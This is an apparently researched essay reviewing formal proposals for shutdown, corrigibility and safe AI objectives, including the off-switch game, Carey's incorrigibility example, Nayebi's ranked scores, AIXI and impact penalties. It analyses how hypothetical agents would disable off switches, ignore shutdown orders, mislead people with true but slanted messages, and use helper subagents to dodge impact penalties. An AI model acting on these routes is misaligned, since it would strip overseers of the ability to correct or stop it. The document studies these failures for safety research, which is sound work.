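*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, gives a robot the goal of helping a human and makes it uncertain about what she wants, rather than adding a shutdown requirement to some other goal. If she reaches for the off switch, the robot learns that it was probably about to do something she would dislike.

Suppose a robot plans an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, which has expected value E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and let her decide. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so she gets max(U, 0), and deferring to her has expected value E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is always at least as good as the other two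 options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose U is +4 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2. Deferring raises it to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the human blocks the action when U is negative.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. She allows the good action with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p, so deferring is worth 2.8(1 − p) − 0.6p = 2.8 − 3.4p. When p is more than about 0.18, this is less than 2.2, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

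The robot tolerates fewer human mistakes as it grows more confident about U. If it becomes 99% sure that U is +4, acting is worth 3.94 and deferring is worth 3.96 − 3.98p, so it stops deferring when she errs more than about 0.5% of the time. In the limit, a robot that is certain of U should defer only to a human who never errs. In the 2016 text's proof of this last result, one equation has its two cases the wrong way round, and as printed it implies that deferring is never worse, however badly the human chooses. Swapping the cases repairs the proof.

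If the robot's beliefs are accurate, it should ignore a human who is a poor judge. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

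The game also leaves out other ways of learning what the human wants. If the robot could learn this from her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary, and then decide for itself. The paper acknowledges this limit and leaves the case of a wrong model to future work.

Later versions of the game kept the main result but added conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts it so that Nature first draws U from a probability distribution. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone may not be enough. The result also relies on both players knowing the same prior distribution, which the paper concedes is unlikely in the real world.

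### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption that the programmers gave the robot a correct model of human reward. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's actual value and advises the robot. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the robot values the bad case at +54.

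The faulty robot assigns the risky action a value of at least 2 regardless of what the human knows, so it always takes that action. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the case is bad, which results in a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other games can yield a gain of at most 2 each, so the average result is negative however well the human plays.

Carey then gave the human a chance to order a shutdown before the damage occurs. The faulty robot ignores the order because it expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. Further learning can't correct the mistake, because it lies in the formula the robot uses to interpret what it learns.

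He also tried several repairs:

- *Force the robot to obey.* If the programmers hard-code obedience to a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path. This earns 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work, the faulty robot takes that route.
- *Offer a large reward for shutting down.* The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the working one, and nobody gets any benefit.
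- *Use a simple form of utility indifference.* The robot receives whatever it would have expected from carrying on once it reached the button. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot something. If it gains even slightly, perhaps by reusing the button's parts, it avoids the button.
- *Test the robot's model first.* Another group had suggested that a robot should follow orders for a while, check whether its model predicts them, and defer for good if it doesn't. Carey imagined a robot whose model treats two different actions as one. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the worse action every time.

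The off-switch theorem is still true in all these cases, but its premise is false, so this is an assumption error. Carey, an outside researcher funded by MIRI, found it within a year or so. He chose the 10% and the −50 himself, so we can't infer from his example how often real designs would fail like this. The example does undermine the theorem as a reason to rely on the switch, since people want an off switch mainly for when something else in the design has gone wrong.

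Carey suggested a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that overrides the rest of the system. The system would also need some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even if its reward model and prior were wrong. He thought this was feasible but didn't construct an example.

Even a robot with the right model may be unable to learn what it needs from watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a human who does what is best for her own goal. Suppose she opens a cupboard that contains both tea and coffee. If opening it is the single best action whichever drink she wants, a robot that gave a 50% probability to her wanting tea will still give it 50% after watching her, however rational she is. The paper instead studies a human who chooses actions that teach the robot her goal, and a robot that interprets them as such.

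### Defining control before designing it

By 2023, researchers had several algorithms but no agreed formal definition of what the algorithms were supposed to achieve. Carey and Everitt proposed one, which they called shutdown instructability. An AI has this property with respect to a particular human if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience:* if she requests shutdown, the AI and any agents it has created shut down.
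- *Vigilance:* the AI ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect shutdown to be better than letting it continue.
- *Caution:* shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero, so the AI can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Researchers proved that such an AI never leaves the human worse off on average than a neutral level of zero. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, and an obedient AI complies. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The expected result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least zero.

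The definition helps explain why obedience matters even for an AI that knows what people want. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out whether she really wants to continue, and does the opposite of what she says. It still shuts down at the right times. But if her values changed so that she simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, it would keep disobeying, and her expected utility would be −1. They proved that obedience and vigilance are exactly what an AI needs to avoid obstructing her after such changes, provided the changes don't make her less vigilant.

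They then assessed the earlier algorithms against this definition. Both kinds of indifference meet it only if an AI with no interest in influencing the button will keep the human vigilant. The approach behind the off-switch game works only in restricted circumstances, such as when the AI can work out the human's values from what it observes. Their own algorithm searches for the best policy that satisfies the three conditions, so it meets the definition whenever any policy can.

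The theorem is correct, but the algorithm needs the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution, and nobody can currently provide that function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who had it could simply tell the AI to maximise it. They also acknowledge that their definition permits some manipulation of the kind the 2015 paper meant to exclude. For example, an AI could cure cancer while tricking people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would still let it run because the good outweighs the harm.

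### Removing the preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that the difficulty comes from assuming that an agent has complete preferences, meaning that it can rank every pair of outcomes. He proved theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to get the shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. He proposed dropping the completeness assumption, so that the agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time.

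Thornley's agent has no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at six, but it isn't indifferent between them. If you are exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar of pay for one of them breaks the tie. Adding a dollar to either run doesn't give the agent a preference between them. It can still prefer earning more to earning less in runs that end at noon, but it has no reason to pay to change when it is shut down.

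Critics objected that an agent with gaps in its preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it with a worse outcome than it started with, so a capable agent would tend to fill in the gaps. Thornley replied that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The reply shows that a capable agent could keep its gaps, but not that training would produce them or that they would last. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly as he proposed. This is some evidence that training can produce the gaps, but those agents are far simpler than a very capable AI. The proposal's main risk is therefore an assumption error, which nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out.

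### Putting obedience first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) claims to provide the first implementable framework for corrigibility with provable guarantees over many steps. Each round, the agent gets five separate scores, in order of priority: for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen so that no gain on the task can justify acting without approval.

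Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 7 and can score at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. An agent that waits gains 7, so even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and does the task as badly as possible, it scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, which is still higher than the best score for acting without approval.

This removes the 0.18 threshold from the off-switch example, because the agent waits for approval no matter how often the human errs. It would also wait for approval from the toddler in the car. A person has to approve every action, which may be impractical for an agent that takes thousands.

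Nayebi avoids the successor problem, which utility indifference failed to solve, by defining the action of creating a new agent so that the new agent inherits the same five values. He says that in practice developers would hard-wire this. He also proves that if attackers can rewrite an agent, no program can determine in every case whether the agent will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

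Soares and colleagues had objected to designs of this general kind ten years earlier. They argued that if an agent has a reason to mislead people and its designers add a penalty for deception, it will look for ways to mislead them that don't meet the definition of deception. Nayebi penalises false statements, and his agent then chooses among the true, low-impact messages available. It sends the one with the highest expected task score, given how the human is likely to respond. If the task score is wrong, that may be a true but slanted message that persuades her to approve something harmful.

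The paper, as posted in July 2025, also contains a specification error in the score for keeping the switch working. Nayebi counts the switch as working in a given state if a human's "off" command to a waiting agent leads to a shutdown outcome. But he defines shutdown outcomes to include everything this command can lead to, from any state. If the switch is broken and the agent keeps running, that counts as a shutdown outcome too. The switch therefore counts as working in every state, and the score is always zero, even for an agent that has just destroyed the switch.

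Nayebi's theorem about many rounds has a different problem. The theorem depends on a discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. The proof requires each safety margin, the least the agent gains in one round by correcting a given fault, to exceed the most it could lose in later rounds. That maximum loss is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task score). Nayebi says suitable weights exist whenever γ is below a threshold, which is at most 1/3.

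If the weight on low impact is w, the margin for low impact is less than w. The three weights above it must each be larger than w, so the sum of the weights is more than 4w. The condition then requires w > 8γw/(1 − γ), so the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. The margin for waiting lowers this limit to 1/11. Nayebi gets a limit of 1/3 by raising w without raising the three weights that must stay above it, which is a proof error. Even at 1/9, the agent values a reward two rounds away at only about 1% of an immediate one, while developers commonly use discount factors of 0.9 or more.

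For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards (capping their size). But if every round's reward lies between −M and M, a correction can gain at most 2M in one round, while the later loss can reach 2Mγ/(1 − γ). When γ is 1/2 or more, that loss is at least 2M, so a uniform cap can't satisfy the condition.

The same theorem guarantees that the human will benefit overall if the agent's errors are small enough. But it permits errors only if the agent's worst expected task score, in rounds without a safety failure, is greater than B, which is impossible because B is the highest possible task score. If the two are equal, the permitted error is zero, so the guarantee covers only an agent that makes no errors and gets the best possible result every time.

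These faults in the switch score, the discount limit and the benefit guarantee follow from the paper's definitions and a few lines of algebra, so any careful referee could have found them. They don't come from a published critique.

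## How have other formal theories of safe objectives fared?

Rules about shutdown let researchers avoid specifying what an AI should value. Other researchers have tried to specify this, to define how an AI should choose once it has a goal, or to limit the damage if the goal is wrong.

### Stating the goal directly

Yudkowsky made his first proposals for building an AI in 1997. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising in late 2002 that, to the extent that these proposals were coherent enough to do anything, he had been like someone planning to build a gun, load it, put it to his own head and pull the trigger. He had written no code that could have done harm, but he didn't accept that as an excuse.

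Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, partway through this period. By his own account, he had noticed the problem of friendliness by then but didn't really believe that he could fail. No experiment exposed the fault, and it took him about five years to see it. In a comment under the 2008 post, he listed three things he would want instead, none of which he had: a precise statement of friendliness, a proof that the AI is friendly when it starts (assuming its transistors work), and a theory of what happens when it modifies itself.

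Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that designers should reward AIs for human happiness, which the machines would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard at first replied that a superintelligent machine wouldn't mistake a tiny picture for a person. In 2012 he published a correction to his 2001 article and proposed that an AI should first infer a model of the world and then calculate utility from it. This design makes it harder for the AI to satisfy its goal by fooling its own sensors, but someone still has to specify what in the model counts as good.

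### Reading the goal off behaviour

An AI could instead infer what people value from everything they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The usual methods assume that people choose the best action, either always or most of the time with random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to infer both what they want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it.

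Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour can't determine both her reward function R and her planner p, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. They represent the person as a pair (p, R), which fits her behaviour π if p(R) = π.

Suppose Ruth smokes every evening. At least three simple pairs fit:

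- She values whatever she does, and plans perfectly.
- She hates whatever she does, and reliably picks the worst option.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that Ruth wants to be healthy but has trouble resisting cigarettes. Nothing she does can show that they are right, because for any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into exactly her behaviour. The proof assumes the AI already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help. Asking her wouldn't help either, because her answer is just more behaviour to explain.

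Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and found that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help. If (p, R) fits Ruth's behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), in which she wants the exact opposite and her planner makes the opposite mistakes. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program, so preferring short programs doesn't distinguish what Ruth wants from its opposite. The three odd pairs above are also about as short as any pair that fits.

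These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest program. The further claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones is only a conjecture. But even if it is false, the AI can go badly wrong, because the pair with the signs reversed is still about as simple as the right one.

The theorem rules out any specification that amounts to "watch people and adopt the simplest account of what they want", but it leaves open learning from people using extra assumptions about how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must already share some, since they often agree about each other's motives. In the off-switch game, for example, the robot assumes that the human is rational or errs in a known way. Researchers have to supply such assumptions, and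 a wrong one is an assumption error that watching people may never reveal.

### Defining the goal by reflection

Some researchers would define the goal by what people would conclude after ideal reflection, an approach usually called indirect normativity (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function U over possible worlds. U(w) is how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the hard part is specifying that process.

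AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to formally specify a safe objective in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012). His specification describes a hypothetical calculation in which a model of a person deliberates with enormous computing resources and outputs a utility function, which the AI maximises. Christiano said he didn't think this was an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

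That is a modest standard, since Yudkowsky's early proposals didn't look obviously terrible to him in 1997 either. Nobody can run the calculation to see its output, so critics can't confirm the claim or produce a clear counterexample. Arbital adds that an AI needs a definition of an action's expected result, and suggests leaving that to the AI too.

### AIXI and the meaning of "optimal"

An AI with a reward to maximise must still decide how to act in a world it doesn't fully understand. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical answer called AIXI. He meant it as a theory of ideal intelligence rather than of safety, but it came with the kind of optimality proof that safety researchers would like.

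At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each environment ν a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, the weighted mixture of all these environments. No computer can calculate this exactly, so AIXI is an ideal for real programs to approximate.

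Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all environments, weighting them as AIXI does.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. This matters little for an agent that only predicts, because switching languages changes the limit on its number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

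Their main construction is called the dogmatic prior. Pick any computable policy π as the dogma. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Now mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. This mixture is a legitimate starting point for AIXI and corresponds to an unlucky choice of language.

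Suppose the agent can pull one of two levers each turn. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right always gives 1. The dogma is "always pull left", and ε is 0.05. The mixture weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.025 for ξ, so AIXI assigns ν a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.525, or about 95.2%, and ξ about 4.8%.

If AIXI pulls the left lever, it soon learns to expect about 0.1. If it pulls the right lever, it expects 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ, or at most 0.048 in total. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.05 from the left lever, it keeps pulling it and never discovers that the right lever gives ten times as much reward. Experience can't correct the mistake, because ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent pulls left.

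Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, it averages about 1/3 per bit, which is worse than guessing at random.

One remedy would be to allow only natural languages, but that requires a definition of "natural". The dogmatic language would pass an obvious test, which is whether short programs can translate between it and a standard language. With ε = 0.05, programs in the standard language need at most five extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translation the other way has to include the dogma, but "always pull left" is short. The test also leaves open how to choose the standard language.

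The Pareto result fails for a different reason: every policy is Pareto optimal, even "do nothing". Any rival to a given policy must first act differently from it at some point. Some computable environment leads both policies to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the given policy does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in every environment. Hutter's theorem is true, but it is no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that does nothing.

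This counts as a specification error, since the formal definition of "optimal" didn't express what anyone meant by the word. The error lasted 13 years, from the publication of the Pareto proof in 2002 until Hutter himself helped expose it. The intelligence score has a similar weakness, because any computable policy can score close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it.

AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and adding an exploration rule produces an agent whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible. But this agent must try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and it can meet the performance standard by entering a trap where its actions no longer make any difference. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), later presented a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting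 at all.

### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty is meant to protect people when designers have left something out of the goal. Designers can usually say what task a robot should do, but not list everything it should leave alone. So they reward the robot for the task and subtract λ times a measure of how much it has changed the world relative to some baseline. A larger λ makes the robot more cautious.

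*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines, the states against which a robot's side effects are measured, in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. If the baseline is the starting state, eaten sushi counts as a change, and the robot takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. The robot doesn't do this if the baseline is what would have happened had it never acted. But with that baseline, a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt then puts it back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

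*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action with doing nothing on that turn. The robot is then penalized only once for moving the vase, so it has no reason to put it back.

The designers also need a way to measure change. An earlier method checked only whether the robot could get back to the baseline state, and so punished one broken vase as heavily as a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability:

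d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (it can never get there) to 1 (it is already there). The penalty therefore grows as the robot puts more states out of reach. It stopped a robot from pushing a box into a corner, which the earlier measure failed to do.

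However, relative reachability penalizes only losses of reachability. A robot that disables its own off switch can reach more states than one that somebody has shut down, so it receives no penalty for disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues pointed out this problem, and in Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the never-acted baseline, robots penalized only for losses did disable the switch.

Turner and colleagues' own measure, attainable utility preservation, counts gains as well as losses. The designers choose some auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward of type i that the robot could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued reward i as well as possible. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

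Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The robot maximises the task reward minus λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Q_i(s, ∅). The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a red button five steps to the west and a blue button six steps to the east. The task gives a reward of 1 when any robot steps on the blue button. The only auxiliary reward gives 1 when any robot steps on the red button. Rewards lose 10% of their value each turn, so reaching the red button in n turns is worth 0.9^n. The robot also has the parts to build a helper.

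| First action | Soonest arrival at red button | Auxiliary value | Penalty after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 turns | 0.531 | 0 |
| Step west | 5 turns | 0.590 | 0.111 |
| Step east | 7 turns | 0.478 | 0.100 |
| Work on the helper | 6 turns | 0.531 | 0 |

The robot receives a penalty of 0.1λ for each step east. If λ is 2, the penalty for the six steps to the blue button is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, which is more than the reward for the task, so the robot won't make the trip itself.

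In experiments, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated auxiliary functions could produce cautious behaviour. This suggests that designers can protect things they never thought to list.

The basic version still failed the off-switch test. In one example, the auxiliary reward is 1 for every turn the robot stays on, and somebody will switch it off unless it disables the switch within two turns. With the same discount, staying on forever is worth 10. Doing nothing on the first turn is also worth 10, because the robot can still disable the switch on the second. Disabling the switch at once therefore incurs no penalty. (Turner and colleagues give 9 for waiting, which omits the first turn's reward, but a penalty of 1 would still be far too small.) Their fix is to predict what happens if the robot does nothing for several turns after either choice. It ends up on if it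 disabled the switch and off if it didn't, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong found a more general way around the penalty, described in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In the corridor, the robot can build a helper and give it this program: "If the robot heads for the red button, keep out of its way. Otherwise, press the blue button however you like." Building the helper incurs no penalty, as the table shows. Switching it on incurs none either, because the penalty is calculated as if the robot will head for the red button, in which case the helper does nothing. From then on the robot stands still, which is the same as doing nothing, so its penalty is always zero while the helper collects the reward with no restriction on how.

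Looking several idle turns ahead weakens this trick. The robot really is idle during those turns, so the prediction now includes what the helper will actually do, and the helper has to leave the robot's access to the red button intact. But Armstrong showed that a helper can still escape part of the penalty. Under the never-acted baseline, for example, a robot is penalized for getting close to the red button, because closeness gives it power over the button. A helper can walk right past the button without being penalized, as long as it doesn't press it. Armstrong traced the problem to the penalty measuring what the agent could do, which lets the agent reduce it by restricting its own future choices.

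Armstrong's examples are hand-built and mostly use one auxiliary reward. With 30 auxiliary rewards, the helper would have to leave many more things undisturbed, and he conceded that these constraints accumulate. He expected a very capable agent to satisfy them anyway, which is plausible but unproved. The counterexamples do show that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work in general.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes problems with impact penalties that arise even when the robot isn't trying to evade them. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the penalty compares the forecast effects of each action with those of doing nothing on that turn, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes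 the door afterwards. The penalty then gives it no reason to close the door. Doing nothing can also be a terrible baseline, as it is for a car driving on a motorway. And in a chaotic world almost any action eventually changes the weather, so a strict penalty stops the robot from acting, while a lenient one may allow real damage.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to do other tasks later. It proves that the agent has no incentive to interfere with events like the sushi dinner if the environment is deterministic and someone supplies a suitable baseline. The paper leaves the choice of baseline to future work. Lindner and colleagues object that the design gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, because the agent keeps earning rewards after it finishes the task.

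Opinions differ on whether impact penalties are worth pursuing. Turner's post *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner but doubted that the work would make much progress on the core problems of alignment. Researchers still use the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty.

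### Counting the proposals

The table is the basis for a rough success rate. It includes proposals that were published as goals, choice rules or restrictions for a general AI agent, and that were definite enough for someone to work out how an agent following them would behave. The shutdown proposals are included. Each entry refers to the first published version, to measure how often an attempt is right before critics have helped to repair it. The table excludes work that doesn't propose an objective, such as the natural latents theorem and the ELK contest.

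| Outcome | Proposals | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or faulted by its author | Yudkowsky's 1997 proposals; Hibbard's happiness reward; causal indifference | 3 |
| Refuted by others | Utility indifference; AIXI's optimality; relative reachability; attainable utility preservation; Nayebi's ranked scores | 5 |
| Valid under stated assumptions, with no known fatal fault in the proof | Armstrong's value selection; the off-switch game; Holtman's agent; shutdown instructability; the future-task reward | 5 |
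| Unexamined or unsettled | Christiano's indirect normativity; Thornley's incomplete preferences | 2 |

Several of these placements are debatable. Hutter helped refute his own claim about AIXI, and Nayebi's entry doesn't rest on a published critique. Requiring mathematics would exclude Yudkowsky's 1997 proposals and Hibbard's reward, leaving 13 entries.

None of the 15 is known to be a safe objective for a very capable AI. Eight have known faults, and the other seven are either unsettled or rely on assumptions that nobody knows how to meet, such as having the human's true utility function. If success only requires a theorem that is true under its assumptions, up to seven of the 15 (47%) could count.

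The table also makes the authors look more careless than they were. Christiano said from the start that his proposal was inadequate, and Krakovna and colleagues said that theirs wasn't a complete solution to side effects. Proposals like these were exploratory, and a counterexample to one doesn't show that anyone would have switched on a dangerous AI. Only Yudkowsky, Hibbard and Nayebi clearly claimed or believed something important that turned out to be false. Hutter is a borderline case, because his theorem was true but showed much less than it seemed to.

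Critics have examined some proposals harder than others, too. Armstrong wrote a series of posts criticizing attainable utility preservation, while other proposals have had few determined critics. Some of the seven surviving proposals may have faults that no one has looked for. The table also omits drafts that researchers abandoned before publishing, and counting those would lower the success rate.

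Even if all 15 attempts failed, that wouldn't show that success is very unlikely. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. That chance is at least 5% as long as p is no more than about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Zero successes in 15 attempts are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 20%.

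The real upper limit is higher because these attempts weren't independent. Turner and colleagues' measure generalises relative reachability, and Holtman worked from Soares and colleagues' list of requirements. Hadfield-Menell worked on both the off-switch game and attainable utility preservation. Most of the proposals also describe an agent that maximises expected reward or utility, so if that model of an agent is wrong, those proposals all fail for the same reason. If the 15 attempts provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the upper limit rises to 45%.

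The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but later researchers could learn from earlier failures. Even without these complications, bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 independent failures.

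## How are errors in these theories found?

In the cases so far, authors caught some of their own mistakes and other people caught the rest, after delays of up to 13 years. They rarely recorded how they found the mistakes. One exception is a false theorem that John Wentworth and David Lorell published in August 2025, which they and their critics analyzed in public comment threads.

### Concepts that two minds share

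The theorem belongs to a theory of "natural latents", which is about how different minds come to share concepts. Anyone who writes an objective about the physical world needs something like it, though it isn't an objective itself. Suppose a specification requires an AI to keep a diamond in a vault. Some variable in the AI's model of the world must represent the diamond, and the programmers need to know which one. A commenter under *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes natural latents as partly meant to solve this problem of identifying which concepts people are referring to.

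A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers. Their answer relies on two conditions. Take two distant pockets of gas in the same container, with temperature as the latent:

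- *Mediation:* once you know the temperature, the details of one pocket tell you nothing about the other.
- *Redundancy:* either pocket alone is enough to work out the temperature.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, she can translate any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation into her own. Only natural latents guarantee this. Bob might use the complete state of either pocket as his latent, so Alice's has to be computable from each pocket alone.

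In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and there are two ways to measure the error in redundancy. Call the latent Λ and the two pockets X₁ and X₂. The "stochastic" version requires

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

where I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) is the number of bits that X₂ adds to what X₁ already tells you about Λ. The "deterministic" version is stricter and requires that either pocket leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ. For example, Alice could define a latent that consists of the temperature and the result of a coin toss. It passes the stochastic test, because neither pocket adds anything about the coin. It fails the deterministic one, because nobody can read the coin off the gas.

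Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists that is nearly as good. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and they spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves. In August they published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and a notice on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* records that they had claimed their own bounty.

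### A bound of nine

The proof relied on a theorem they had just published in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. To resample the temperature, you ignore its actual value and draw a new one, Λ′, at random, using the probability of each temperature given only the second pocket. Because Λ′ depends only on the second pocket, the first gives no further information about Λ′ once you know the second, so one of the two redundancy errors is exactly zero. According to the theorem, the other error, I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁), was at most 9ε.

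Their argument had three steps:

- *Shrink the errors.* Replace Λ with a display that shows its value one time in a million and is otherwise blank. Every error shrinks by a factor of a million, so the ratios between them stay the same. It is therefore enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
- *Approximate.* The errors are KL divergences, a standard measure of the cost of using one probability distribution when another is correct. When two distributions are nearly the same, the KL divergence is close to the first important term of a series, which is proportional to the square of an ordinary straight-line distance.
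- *Add up the distances.* The path from one end to the other has three legs, each at most √ε long in suitable units. The whole distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

About eight weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported that the first two steps are incompatible. The approximation needs the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, and shrinking doesn't change the ratio. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome probability p = 0.4 and the other gives it q = 0.1. After shrinking, these become 4 in ten million and 1 in ten million. The difference is now tiny, but p is still four times q. The third-order term of the series, which the approximation drops, is u/3 times the size of the term it keeps, where u = 1 − √(q/p). Here u is ½, so the dropped term is one sixth as large as the kept one, however far the errors shrink.

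Wentworth and Lorell first responded that the third-order term still goes to zero, because the whole expression is multiplied by a shrinking probability. This is true, but the term they kept goes to zero just as fast. They accepted the objection after checking the mathematics and the code.

### Why nobody believed the counterexamples

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. A simpler counterexample shows what goes wrong. Suppose a building has two smoke alarms, and on almost every night both are silent. With a small probability b both sound, and with the same probability only the second sounds. Let Λ be whether the first alarm sounds.

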